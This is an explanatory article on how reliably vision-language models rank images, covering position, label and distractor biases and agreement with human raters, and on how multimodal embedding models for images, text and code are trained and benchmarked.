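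Finally, the five best photographs may not make the best set of five, since a shop that ranks by sharpness could end up with five nearly identical front views. In *Sequential Multimodal Evidence Optimization for Product Media Ranking in E-Commerce* (2026), Dey, McIntyre and Sinha of Amazon argue that a product's pictures work together and should not be ranked independently. Their system learned from records of what shoppers viewed and bought. Using past sessions rather than a live test, they estimate that its ordering would raise the share of shoppers who buy by 5.5%.

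A shop without such data can still choose a varied set. It could ask the model to sort the photographs into groups, such as front view, back view, inside view, close-up and someone wearing the backpack, and then to rank the photographs within each group. Taking the best photograph from each group gives five different views, and no ranking request has to include all 20 images.

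## How far can a model's ranking of images be trusted?

A strong VLM usually picks the better of two images when people clearly prefer one. In a 2026 test on edited photographs, GPT-5.5 agreed with people on 85% of the pairs for which it named a winner, and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 89%. A model's exact ranking of several similar images is much less reliable. Many open models change their choice when the order of the images changes, or when someone adds a plainly worse image.

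A model's ranking of images can be unreliable or invalid. A ranking is reliable if the model gives the same answer again when nothing relevant has changed, and valid if the answer is right, which usually means that it matches people's judgement. A model that always put backpack photographs with a blue background first would be reliable but not valid. An unreliable model can't be fully valid, because at least one of two contradictory answers is wrong.

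### Swapping two images

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an image because of its place in the request. A developer can measure it by showing the model each pair twice, with the images swapped the second time, and counting the pairs in which the model picks the same position both times.

Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of backpack photographs in both orders. It picks the same photograph both times in 70 pairs, whichever comes first in 24, and whichever comes second in 6. Its choice depends on the order in 30 pairs, so its position bias is 30%. If people agree with it on 60 of the 70 stable pairs, its average accuracy over the 200 answers is 75%, because each of the 30 unstable pairs gives one right answer and one wrong one. With a position bias of b, average accuracy can be at most 1 − b/2, which is 85% here.

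*AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on models that compare videos. UniRM, a model trained to predict human preferences, had a position bias of 29.89% on one video test and 10.44% on another. Han and colleagues' own model, trained on experts' preferences, had a position bias of 16.42% and 10.54%, so the training helped on only one of the tests. A model's position bias on one test is evidently a poor guide to its bias on another.

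Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, showed models 616 pairs of edited photographs. The images in each pair were two attempts to follow the same editing instruction, and the model could choose either one or declare a tie. Swapping the order of the images reversed 60.9% of verdicts from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus. Repeating the same request reversed only 10.5%, so most of the reversals came from the order rather than random variation.

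People had a clear preference in 438 of the pairs. The table compares the models' accuracy on these pairs when they saw only one order with their accuracy when counting only verdicts that stayed the same after the order was swapped. Brackets show the share of pairs that got a verdict.

| Model | Same preference after a swap | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, both orders agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90% | 88.5% (84%) | 91.4% (77%) |
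| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 84.5% (93%) | 89.0% (81%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 87.8% (98%) | 92.8% (79%) |
| GPT-4o with a published scoring guide | 69% | 72.6% (94%) | 82.7% (64%) |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 35% | 49.9% (98%) | 36.7% (31%) |

Requiring agreement mostly removes doubtful pairs instead of resolving them. For GPT-5.5, it cut wrong verdicts from about 14% of all pairs to 9%, but it also cut right verdicts from 78% to 72%. Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily accurate, since those of Qwen3.5 Plus were worse than guesses. Allowing ties helps only if the model uses them. Gemini, the most stable model, named no winner in 16% of pairs, while Qwen3.5 Plus did so in 2%.

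Another remedy, from Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, is to keep every pair and add up the model's log-odds from both orders. If P is the probability that the model gives to image X being better, the log-odds are ln(P/(1 − P)). A constant preference for the first slot raises the log-odds when X comes first and lowers them equally when X comes second, so it cancels in the sum. Suppose P is 90% with X first and 40% with X second. Counting votes gives a tie, but the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, and their sum of 1.79 favours X.

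Chang and colleagues tested this on 729 image pairs from MJ-Bench, in which people had chosen the image that better matched a caption. The gap between the second and third columns below is the share of pairs in which the model picked the first slot both times, minus the share in which it picked the second slot both times. Position bias is therefore at least as large as the gap.

| Open model | Right when the better image is first | Right when it is second | Position bias, at least | Right, one random order | Right, both orders summed |
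|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.4% | 43.3% | 43% | 64.8% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.6% | 45.1% | 41% | 65.8% | 70.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 83.2% | 49.7% | 33% | 66.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.6% | 57.2% | 21% | 67.9% | 70.2% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 68.4% | 61.0% | 7% | 64.7% | 64.5% |

Using the sum improved the four general models' scores by two to six points. UnifiedReward, a model trained to judge images, was the least biased and gained nothing. It was also the least accurate when both orders counted. The method requires the model's probabilities, so it mainly suits open models.

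### Places and labels in a longer list

Models that choose the best image from a set can be just as sensitive to order. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B choose the best of three or four generated images for each of 300 requests, showing each set in three orders. The model chose the first image 49% of the time, compared with the 28% expected if it chose each position equally often, and its choice changed with the order for 60% of the requests. When the request was for a picture of a Chilean family lunch, it chose the first image in all three orders, so people's average rating of its choice was 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 out of 1, depending only on the order.

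Over all requests, random choice would have given an average rating of 0.730 and perfect choice 0.929. The model's choices averaged 0.770 with one order and 0.795 with a vote over the three orders. The vote therefore raised the model's share of the possible gain over random choice from about a fifth to about a third.

Seo also tried acting only when the model made the same choice in all three orders. The 40% of choices that passed beat random choice by 0.141, while the rejected ones were slightly worse than random. The same filter mostly rejected good choices from the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, which had almost no position bias in this test. Agreement between Qwen3-VL-4B and a weaker model was also a bad filter, since both favoured early positions and could agree for that reason alone.

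A model's ranking can favor images shown late, not only those shown first. When Qwen3-VL-8B ranked eight images in one of Chang and colleagues' experiments, it put one of the last two shown on top 55% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

A model that seems to prefer images in a certain position may instead prefer a certain label. Chang and colleagues labelled three images 1, 2 and 3, then reversed the numbers without moving the images. Before the reversal, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the last image, number 3, in 45% of sets. Afterwards it chose the last image in 19% of sets and the first image, now number 3, in 66%. Shuffling the images therefore isn't enough to tell the two preferences apart if the labels always stay in the same positions.

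In a related check, Vu and colleagues moved every candidate image one place along, so that each got a new letter. Their base model chose the same image under its new letter on 37% of questions. A version they trained to judge images did so on 58%, though its choices depended only slightly more on the criterion in the question than the base model's did.

The next table shows the order sensitivity and validity of Qwen3-VL-8B. The third column shows how often shuffling eight images changed the model's top pick. The last column comes from a test with human ratings and nine images per request. In that column, 0% means the model did no better than a random pick, and 100% means it always found the best-rated image.

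| Way of asking | Requests for eight images | Top pick changed by a shuffle | Share of the possible gain in human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each image alone | 8 | 0% | 31.0% |
| One list | 1 | 62.5% | 27.6% |
| List, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Pairs, one order | 28 | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Pairs, both orders, votes | 56 | 15.6% | 35.1% |
| Pairs, both orders, summed log-odds | 56 | 0% | 38.0% |

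Scoring each image alone avoids order effects, but it captures less of the gain than several methods affected by image order, because its scores barely differ between similar images. Even the best method captured well under half of the gain. Only three people rated each image, so which one counted as "best" was partly luck, and no model could have reached 100%.

Comparing every pair isn't always necessary to find the best image. A developer can take the winner of one listwise request and compare it with each of the other seven images in both orders, which takes 14 requests. If it wins every time, it is the overall winner. Otherwise, the process continues with an image that beat it. Chang and colleagues calculate that this would take an average of 24 requests, instead of 56 for every pair, and choose the same image.

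### Repeated runs and circular preferences

Repeating an identical request can't reveal position bias, because a model that always picks the first image gives the same answer each time. When Huang and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-VL-32B on the same comparisons, repeating the request reversed 1.2% of its verdicts, while swapping the order of the images reversed 45.5%.

Some models are less consistent when they score images than when they choose between two. When Huang and colleagues asked for the same ratings again, Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores changed by about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale, GPT-5.5's by nearly one point and Kimi K2.5's by only 0.2. Yet Gemini was the most consistent of the five models when it compared pairs. A developer therefore needs to test a model's reliability with the same method that will be used for the ranking.

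Pairwise choices can also contradict one another. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, no ranking fits all three results. Choosing at random would produce such a circle in a quarter of all triples, and real models do better. In 4.3% of Chang and colleagues' 256 groups of eight images, circular preferences left no image that beat all the others. When models judged written answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports circles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

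A model can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A without choosing at random, because it may be judging by several qualities. Suppose the order of three photographs is A, B, C by sharpness, B, C, A by framing, and C, A, B by lighting. Two of the three qualities then favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes such circles in language models' preferences to a mixture of several consistent orders. If that is right, asking the model to judge by a single quality should produce fewer circles.

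When some preferences still form a circle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), Chang and colleagues first drop any image that loses to a rival that also beats everything the image beats. They then rank the remaining images by number of wins. This recovered 64.2% of the possible gain on a learned quality score, compared with 62.7% for counting wins alone. The improvement is small because circles are rare.

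### When an irrelevant image changes the winner

If a model prefers photograph A to photograph B, adding a blurred photograph should not make it prefer B. Chang and colleagues tested this on 300 prompts. For each prompt, they took the three images that people had ranked highest and added a fourth that the model itself scored at least a point below the top two and rejected when comparing them in pairs, whichever image came first.

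They tried up to 50 such images on each set and checked whether the winner depended on which one they had added. To control for random variation, they repeated the test with 50 nearly identical copies of a single bad image, with tiny changes in brightness and compression. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the winner depended on the added image in 40.1% of sets, against 9.0% for the copies. Across all five models, the difference was 22 to 31 percentage points. The bad image almost never won, but it changed which of the good images did.

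Trying 50 images is a way to find the worst case. One added image changed the winner in 19% to 27% of sets, but a copy did so equally often and a plain grey square nearly as often. Any extra content in the request seems to affect close decisions. When the choice was easy because people had ranked the three original images first, fifth and ninth, the difference for Qwen3-VL-32B shrank from 22 points to 9.

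Most remedies failed. On Qwen3-VL-8B, averaging over orders reduced the 31-point difference only to 26, and strengthening the marker tokens between images, which had helped some models keep images apart, left it at 31. FOCUS, which covers the other images with noise, stopped the switches but let the bad image win about a quarter of the time. Scoring each image alone and dropping the weak ones before making the list cut the difference to four points, but it did not help when an added image scored within a point of the best. Comparing pairs in both orders cut the difference to 1.4 points, since a request with two images has no third image to interfere.

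In their one check on a recent commercial model, Chang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5.5 the three images per set that had most often misled Qwen3-VL-8B. Claude's choice changed in 15.8% of 120 sets. Asking the same question again three times changed it in 18.3% of 60 sets. The images that misled Qwen therefore don't seem to mislead Claude, but Claude's choices among close candidates vary so much between repeats that a small effect would not show up.

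### How closely models agree with people

People disagree about images too, so a model's agreement with people only means something next to people's agreement with each other. One measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between images. In *XPASS-Vis* (2026), 129 people rated art, fashion and landscapes for beauty, and the figure for a single rater was between 0.19 and 0.24. Averaging helps. If one rater has reliability r, the average of n raters has reliability

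n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

When agreement between individual raters is r = 0.23, the ratings of 14 people have to be averaged to reach a reliability of 0.8. Professionals don't agree much more than that. In *AUV-Bench* (2026), agreement between professionals on three criteria for interface design was 0.33 to 0.40 on a similar scale. For the quality of the wording, the average of three ratings had a reliability of 0.61. Even a model that gave every design its true score would correlate with that average at only about √0.61, or 0.78.

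A good human reference takes many judgements. In *Fine-grained Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2026), ten trained people compared every pair in each series and could call a pair equal. With the same method, the shop's 20 backpack photographs would need 1,900 judgements.

**Image quality and matching a description.** On broad questions about generated images, VLMs agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. In *ImagenWorld*, the rank correlation between a VLM and people was 0.57 for content coherence and 0.70 for how well the image fitted the request, about the same as between people. The VLM did worse than people on visual defects. Chang and colleagues' two Qwen3-VL models compared pairs of images in both orders. They picked the same winner as people from three images about 70% of the time (against 33% for guessing) and agreed with people on about 80% of pairs (against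 50%).

A model's score may reflect an image's overall quality even when the question is about one specific attribute. *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-ended Image Quality Perception* (2026) tested this on 180 images, using average ratings from six people (reliability 0.859). Q-Align, a model trained to score image quality, often gave 4 or more to images that people had rated 3 or less on the attribute in question. The rate of such errors was 44.4% for Q-Align and 8.6% for PACE, the paper's own method.

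**Aesthetics.** Trained scorers can predict people's aesthetic choices well, but their accuracy depends heavily on the images. In *EZCAM* (2026), the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small model trained on human ratings, agreed with 87.9% of 1,609 human choices among 120 images, and the VLM-based ArtiMuse agreed with 86.5%. Han and colleagues found that scorers with the same names agreed with only 56% and 52% of experts' choices between videos, little better than guessing. Models they trained on such choices reached about 69%.

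The closest evidence from medicine concerns diagnosis, not ranking, and it does not justify letting a general-purpose vision-language model (VLM) order scans by urgency. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three radiologists judged 80 difficult X-rays and agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.268, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their majority answer was right in 76.3% of cases, while a program that received only text scored 83.8%. Every correct answer was "yes", so a system could score well just by saying "yes" often. In *See-in-Pairs* (2025), a general-purpose Qwen model scored between 50% and 58% on pneumonia and fluid in the lungs, where guessing gives 50%.

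### Preferences unrelated to the criterion

Some image features that are irrelevant to the question can still change a model's verdict. Huang and colleagues added such features to edited photographs, kept the instruction to the model the same, and compared the ratings before and after. People checked that the requested edit was still intact. The table shows the average change in the editing-quality rating, which runs from 1 to 10.

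| What changed | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small, unrelated sticker | −1.06 | −1.41 | −0.88 |
| A word printed across the top | −1.07 | −0.77 | −0.58 |
| A black border | −0.45 | −0.34 | +0.02 |
| Brightness up by 20% | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| Colour saturation up by 20% | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| A note that earlier reviewers rated the edit very highly | +0.62 | +0.41 | +0.50 |

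The sticker covered at most 4% of the picture. Part of the penalty may be fair, since a person might also mark down a photograph with a sticker on it, but Huang and colleagues didn't collect human ratings of both versions. The effect of the false note can't be defended in this way. In the pairwise test, they told the models that 90% of people preferred a particular image. When people had rejected that image, agreement with people fell by 19 to 29 points for all five models. Ranking requests should therefore leave out captions and earlier scores.

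*Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) found that visual manipulations could also inflate a VLM's ratings of generated images. Comparing images directly reduces this sensitivity but doesn't eliminate it. In Huang and colleagues' pairwise test, saturation, a photo filter and a watermark had little effect, but the sticker and the printed word still tended to make an image lose.

Combining several models' scores reduces bias only when the models are biased in different directions. Taking the median of the five models' standardised scores nearly cancelled the effect of naming the image's generator, which had raised some models' scores and lowered others'. The sticker still lowered the median by 0.45 standard deviations, because it had lowered all five models' scores.

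Evidence that VLMs favour AI-generated images is weak. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini judged whether images looked real. None favoured images from its own company, and Gemini accepted 99.4% of real images but only 43.8% of synthetic ones. However, the models were asked about realism, so they were right to mark down synthetic images, and they might show a different preference if asked about beauty. The bias is clearer for text. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), VLMs tended to favour image captions they had written themselves.

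Huang and colleagues did not vary the images' resolution. Larger images keep finer detail, so a model could prefer them for reasons unrelated to the criterion. Sending every candidate at the same size, without borders or printed labels, removes that difference.

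## How do images, text and code come to share one embedding space?

Ranking a large collection with a VLM is too slow and expensive, so software first narrows it down by comparing embeddings. Image and text embeddings are comparable because the embedding model learned from millions or billions of matching pairs, such as photographs and their captions. Training moved the embeddings of each matching pair closer together and pushed those of mismatched items apart, without anyone deciding in advance what each number in an embedding stands for.

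The method dates from 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP. On a set of 36 image tasks, CLIP ranks the right item first 38% of the time on average, compared with 81% for OpenEmbed-9B, an open model from December 2026.

### Learning from matched pairs

Suppose a developer trains a model on screenshots of an online shop and one-line descriptions of them. Each training step uses a batch of pairs, in this case three: a product page, a login form and an error message, each with its description. The model turns all six items into vectors and scales each vector to length 1, so multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the results gives their cosine similarity. The training code then computes this similarity between every screenshot and every description.

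Say the product page has a similarity of 0.30 with its own description, 0.25 with the login form's and 0.20 with the error message's. The two wrong descriptions serve as negatives. The usual training loss, called InfoNCE, converts the similarities into a probability of choosing the right description:

p = exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

loss = −ln p

Here s₊ is the similarity with the right description, the sum runs over all three descriptions, and τ is the temperature, a small positive number.

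| Temperature | Similarities divided by temperature | Probability of the right description | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15, 12.5, 10 | 0.92 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

The right description comes first in both rows, but at a temperature of 1 the probability is barely better than a one-in-three guess.

A low temperature also makes training concentrate on the negatives closest to a correct match. Training pushes a negative away with a force of pⱼ/τ, where pⱼ is the probability the formula gives to that negative. At a temperature of 0.02, training pushes the login form's description away 12 times as hard as the error message's. At 1, the difference is about 5%. A low temperature therefore makes the model more sensitive to faulty data, because training treats a second description that fits the screenshot equally well as a negative and pushes it away especially hard.

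Large batches need a low temperature. According to *Clipstral* (2026), a report on an embedding model from Mistral, each training step on images used about 150,000 pairs. With that many pairs, a temperature of 1 would give the right description a probability of only about 1 in 20,000, even if its similarity were 1 and all the others' were −1. At a temperature of 0.02, a right description with a similarity of 0.30 gets a probability of 96% if all the others are at 0. A cosine similarity of 0.30 can therefore be a confident match and does not mean "30% similar".

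The model repeats the calculation in the other direction, matching each description against the screenshots, and averages the two results to get the final loss. Clipstral learned its temperature during training. *ResComEmb* (2026), presented as a way to make embeddings more compact, fixed its temperature at 0.03.

### Choosing the negatives

In a batch of 150,000 pairs, each image has 149,999 negatives, and some will be close to the right answer by chance. Batches that large take a lot of computing resources with a large VLM. ResComEmb used batches of 64 pairs, which leaves 63 negatives per item, most of them too obviously wrong to teach the model much. For example, a tax form doesn't help a model learn to tell two product pages apart. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which are wrong items that closely resemble the right one.

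Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel as the Common Language*, make wrong answers by replacing one relevant element of the right item with a different one of the same type, without changing the layout. The edited item is added to the sum in the denominator of the InfoNCE formula. In the shop example, the edited product page might show a different price in the same place.

Other developers search their training data for hard negatives. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of this search, using an average score over images, documents, video, speech and other audio. The model scored 31.47 without any search, 34.03 with both text and media hard negatives, and 30.20 with only text ones, so adding one kind alone can be worse than adding none.

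The opposite problem is a "negative" that is actually a correct match. If two pages in a batch both fit the caption "a product page", plain InfoNCE penalizes the model for matching the caption to the page it wasn't paired with. *Omni2Vec* (Shen, 2026) uses a loss that allows several correct answers for one query.

### Two encoders trained together

CLIP has separate encoders for images and text that share only an output space. Clipstral, which Mistral released on 30 November 2026, has the same basic design. Its image encoder has 409 million parameters and produces one vector for each 28×28-pixel square. It then takes the largest value at each vector position across all squares and converts the result into 1,024 numbers. The text encoder has 783 million parameters and converts the last token's vector into 1,024 numbers as well. The model uses another 50 million parameters for video.

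Mistral trained the two encoders on a pool of about 7.6 billion image-text pairs, which took 6.1 days on 512 GPUs, and then compared the model with other open models. The retrieval score in the table is the share of searches in which the right item ranked first, averaged over text-to-image and image-to-text searches. For classification, a model compares each image with a list of class names and picks the closest.

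| Model | Design | Parameters | Image retrieval | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipstral | Two encoders | 1.24 billion | 80.2% | 79.2% |
| PE-Core-G (Meta) | Two encoders | 2.42 billion | 71.0% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B (Alibaba) | VLM | 2.13 billion | 77.5% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B (Alibaba) | VLM | 8.14 billion | 82.7% | 72.9% |

Much of Clipstral's lead in retrieval over models of similar size comes from news photographs, captions longer than most two-encoder models can take in, and languages other than English. When the news photographs are excluded, Clipstral scores 78.8% and Google's much smaller EmbeddingGemma 2 scores 78.7%. Mistral also reported each model's best result on each dataset across four image sizes and three ways of fitting the image. A developer has to pick one setting in advance and will probably get somewhat lower scores.

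Two separate encoders have a weakness: image and text never interact before the final comparison. A search with a photograph of a jacket and the words "the same in green" needs one embedding that combines both. In results compiled by Yuan and colleagues, CLIP scored only 9.1% on tasks in which the query is an image plus a question, while the newer VLM2Vec-V2 scored 56.3%.

### A VLM turned into an embedder

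VLM2Vec-V2 starts from a VLM already trained to relate images to words. It uses the vector at the end of the sequence as the embedding, instead of generating an answer, and adjusts the model with contrastive training. An image and a question pass through the same layers, so one embedding can represent both together. *VLM2Vec-V2* (Meng, 2026) extended the approach from images to videos and document pages.

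OpenEmbed is a family of such models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Xie (2026, *OpenEmbed*) trained them on 51 million pairs from 122 datasets, far fewer than Clipstral's billions. A second training stage adds distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce another model's outputs. The two-billion-parameter version beat VLM2Vec-V2 by 14 points on images and 11 on documents. Xie attributes the gains to four changes: a wider range of tasks, light adaptation of the vision encoder, page images added as negatives, and the distillation. Xie also released the data and code, unlike the companies behind the leading models.

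Many of these models accept an instruction with each input, so the same picture can get different embeddings for different purposes. In Mistral's tests, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B scored 77.5% on image retrieval with instructions written for each task and 74.4% with a general one. A developer may therefore gain as much from testing several instructions on a few hundred labelled searches as from switching to a better model.

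This takes extra computation, because every image in the collection and every query has to pass through a network designed to write text. Wu (2026) argues in *NeoMME* that this overhead is unnecessary. Wu trained a single encoder from scratch on text and raw image patches, in versions with 260 million and 800 million parameters. These models search document pages less accurately than the best large ones, but they are small enough to index pages quickly.

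### Fitting images to a frozen text model

A company with millions of stored text embeddings may not want to recompute them to add images. Any change to the text encoder alters the vectors it produces, so the stored ones no longer match new queries.

Omni-Embed-Mini avoids this by leaving the text model alone and training only the parts that process other media:

1. A captioning model writes a detailed description of each training image, about 126 words on average.
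2. The frozen text model turns the description into an embedding.
3. Training adjusts small adapters on the image encoder until the image's own embedding lands close to that of its description and away from others.

The method needed only about 228,000 training items. The text score stayed the same at every stage because no text parameter changed. Kurpath and colleagues found that detailed captions mattered more than any other design choice they tested. Replacing the original short captions with detailed ones raised the image score from 17.6 to 26.2 and the video score from 4.7 to 18.8.

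This design limits the image side to what the descriptions mention, and accuracy was modest. The 0.9-billion-parameter model averaged 36.3 over six kinds of data, against 47 to 53 for open models at least 2.7 times its size. A 2.3-billion-parameter version reached 51.4, but its skill with images comes from Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, an existing VLM already trained to embed images, which it starts from and whose image processing it leaves unchanged.

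Larger companies also keep old text embeddings usable. NVIDIA did so when it added document images to its text models, as Oldridge (2026) reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*. IBM's Granite Embedding Vision R2 can search text collections that a company has already indexed with the matching text-only model.

### Turning every input into an image

RenderEmbed, the model from Yuan and colleagues, instead converts text into images. Software typesets a query or caption as an image, places any photographs beside it in the original order, and sends the combined image through a VLM's vision encoder. All training examples, whether they began as text, images or both, therefore update the same path through the network.

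The three-billion-parameter RenderEmbed scored 70.8% on the 36 image tasks, against 69.1% for MetaEmbed, a model of the same size that takes text as text. RenderEmbed's lead was 2.1 points on types of data absent from training. It also uses a different training loss and a new way of forming its vectors, so rendering alone doesn't account for the gain. RenderEmbed did worse than MoCa-3B, another three-billion-parameter model, at finding a described object in a picture (83.2% against 88.6%).

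Text rendered as an image also uses visual tokens and has to be legible. The developers searched for a font and layout that worked well within a token budget, and they trained the model to rank the same content similarly in different layouts.

### One vector or many

A single vector has to summarise a whole page. Many retrievers of documents instead store one vector for each part of the page and compare them with the vectors of the query only at search time, which is why the method is called late interaction or late matching. The score, known as MaxSim, is

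s(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ qᵢ·dⱼ

To score a page, the model compares each query vector qᵢ with every page vector dⱼ, keeps the highest similarity for each qᵢ, and adds these up. For example, the query "invoice from Oslo" can be simplified to two vectors, one for "invoice" and one for "Oslo". On an invoice with an Oslo address, "invoice" might match the heading at 0.8 and "Oslo" the address at 0.7, for a total of 1.5. On an invoice from Bergen, the total might be 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. With only one vector per page, the embeddings could easily capture little more than that both pages are invoices.

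Representing each page with many vectors takes more storage and computation than using one. IBM's model stores about 600 vectors per page, so a query of 20 vectors needs 12,000 comparisons per page instead of one. The model produces a single vector for fast search and the many vectors for accurate matching in the same pass (Florian, 2026, *Granite Embedding Vision R2*). It can process about 35 pages per second on one NVIDIA H200 GPU, or 100,000 screenshots in about 48 minutes.

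The table shows how much storage a million pages need, with each number in a single vector taking four bytes. Tencent's *WeMM-Embedding-9B* is built on a vision-language model and produces long embeddings. *EVIE* (Sun, 2026) stores many vectors and can compress them by grouping similar neighbouring parts of a page and keeping one average vector per group.

| Index | Storage per page | Storage for a million pages |
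|---|---|---|
| One vector of 1,024 numbers (Clipstral) | 4.1 KB | 4.1 GB |
| One vector of 4,096 numbers (WeMM-Embedding-9B) | 16.4 KB | 16.4 GB |
| Many vectors (EVIE-4.5B, uncompressed) | about 524 KB | about 524 GB |
| Many vectors (EVIE-4.5B, compressed) | 4.1 KB | 4.1 GB |

The compressed index is 128 times smaller and takes no more space than a single vector of 1,024 numbers. Compression loses some accuracy. Wu compressed NeoMME's index by a factor of 255 and kept over 95% of its score.

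Developers can also shorten each vector. Matryoshka training makes the first few hundred numbers of an embedding usable as an embedding on their own. EVIE offers six lengths from one model, so a developer can shrink the index without processing the pages again.

### How code enters the space

Source code is text, so any text encoder accepts it. An encoder can place a function that sorts products by price near the question "How do I order items by price?" because its underlying language model was trained on a lot of code with plain-language comments. Some services embed only code, such as Mistral's *Codestral Embed* (2025), which can't take screenshots. It accepts up to about 8,000 tokens at a time and costs $0.15 per million tokens, so embedding 100,000 files of 1,000 tokens each would cost $15.

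Even in a shared space, the embedding of an HTML file may not be close to that of a screenshot of the page it draws. A model that learned only from photographs and captions was never trained to place `background: orange` near orange pixels. A developer can teach this by running the code in a browser, capturing the page, and using the code and the picture as a matching pair. Software can make such pairs in bulk, and can also make hard negatives, for example by changing only `orange` to `red` in the code. CodeMMR, a model trained on text, code and images together, and MMCoIR, a test of searches between code and images, both address this problem.

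RenderEmbed renders every input as an image, but an HTML file typeset this way shows the characters of the code, so the model still has to learn what a browser would draw from them.

### What the standard tests contain

MMEB-V2 is the most widely used general test of multimodal embeddings. It has 78 tasks in three families, and in each task a model ranks a set of candidates for every query.

- **Images (36 tasks).** Ten are classification, ten are questions about an image, 12 are retrieval and four are grounding, which means finding the part of a picture that fits a description. The score is how often the right candidate comes first.
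- **Video (18 tasks).** Five each are classification, questions and retrieval, and three ask for a particular moment in a video. The score is the same.
- **Visual documents (24 tasks).** The model finds the page that answers a question. The score is nDCG@5, which rewards placing the right page high in the top five.

None of the three families covers code. A newer version, MMEB-V3, has 190 tasks and adds text, audio and tasks for AI agents.

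| Model | Tasks covered | Score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeMM-Embedding-9B (August 2026) | All 78 | 80.6 | Official leaderboard |
| OmniEVIE (November 2026) | All 78 | 78.0 | Its developers |
| OpenEmbed-9B (December 2026) | 36 image tasks | 81.1 | Its developer |
| OpenEmbed-9B (December 2026) | 24 document tasks | 82.4 | Its developer |
| RenderEmbed (2026) | 36 image tasks | 70.8 | Its developers |
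| VLM2Vec-V2, two billion parameters | 36 image tasks | 64.9 | Yuan and colleagues |
| CLIP (2021) | 36 image tasks | 37.8 | Yuan and colleagues |

The image-task rows are comparable with each other, but not with the rows for all 78 tasks, which include the harder video tasks. Small differences can also depend on the test settings. OmniEVIE scored 60.06 on MMEB-V3 against 59.33 for WeMM-Embedding-9B, but *OmniEVIE* (2026) reports that the model's score falls to 59.76 when it sees only the official eight frames of each video, which cuts its lead by about 40%.

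Averages also hide large differences between tasks. In *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), Google's small open model scored 87.4 on ImageNet-R, which tests classification of objects in drawings, sculptures and other artistic images. But it scored 18.9 on questions about charts and 27.9 on FashionIQ, which combines a photograph of a garment with a requested change. For a shop that wants to support searches like "the same in green", the FashionIQ score is more useful than the average.

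Scores also depend on the number of candidates. In MMEB's version of the news photograph test, each query has its own set of 1,000. Finding the right photograph among a million is much harder, so a score of 81 on MMEB-V2 doesn't predict how often a search of a large archive will succeed.

ViDoRe V3 tests only document page retrieval, across eight subject areas and six languages, and scores it with nDCG@10. It is harder than the document tasks in MMEB-V2.

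| Model | Vectors per page | nDCG@10 on ViDoRe V3 |
|---|---|---|
| EVIE-8B | Many | 66.75 |
| EVIE-4.5B, compressed | Many, compressed | 59.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | One | 58.37 |

EVIE's developers tested their own models, and OmniEVIE's developers tested the Qwen model. Sun reports that EVIE-8B scored 1.43 points higher than the best model from any other developer. The models in the first two rows differ in size as well as compression, so compression alone accounts for less than the seven-point gap between them. Oldridge reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Embed led the public leaderboard on 30 November 2026 among models that use one vector per page.

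### Commercial services

The main hosted services for embedding images and text are Google's Gemini Embedding 2, Voyage multimodal-3.5, Cohere's Embed v4 and Amazon's embedding models. Their developers don't release the weights, so customers pay to use the models through an API. Alibaba, Tencent, NVIDIA, IBM, Google and Mistral offer open-weight models that a company can run on its own machines.

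Open embedding models have caught up with paid APIs in two comparisons, though both come from people with a competing model. Xie reports that OpenEmbed-9B beats the published scores of the Google, Amazon and Voyage services on ViDoRe V3 and on DOCCI, a test with long image descriptions. In the comparison by Kurpath and colleagues, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 averaged 49.5 over six kinds of data, between the 47.3 and 52.9 of the open models with more than two billion parameters.

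Changing services later is expensive because a company has to process its whole collection again. Each training run arranges its space differently, so vectors from two unrelated models aren't comparable even if they have the same length. The company also has to reprocess everything if its provider retires the model. With open weights, it can keep running the old version for as long as it likes.

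## How well can a search match pictures with code?

An analyst may have a chart from an old report and need the script that drew it. A web developer may have a screenshot and want the HTML behind it, or have a piece of diagram code and want the picture it draws. A VLM that writes code from pictures can also use the closest matches a search finds as examples.

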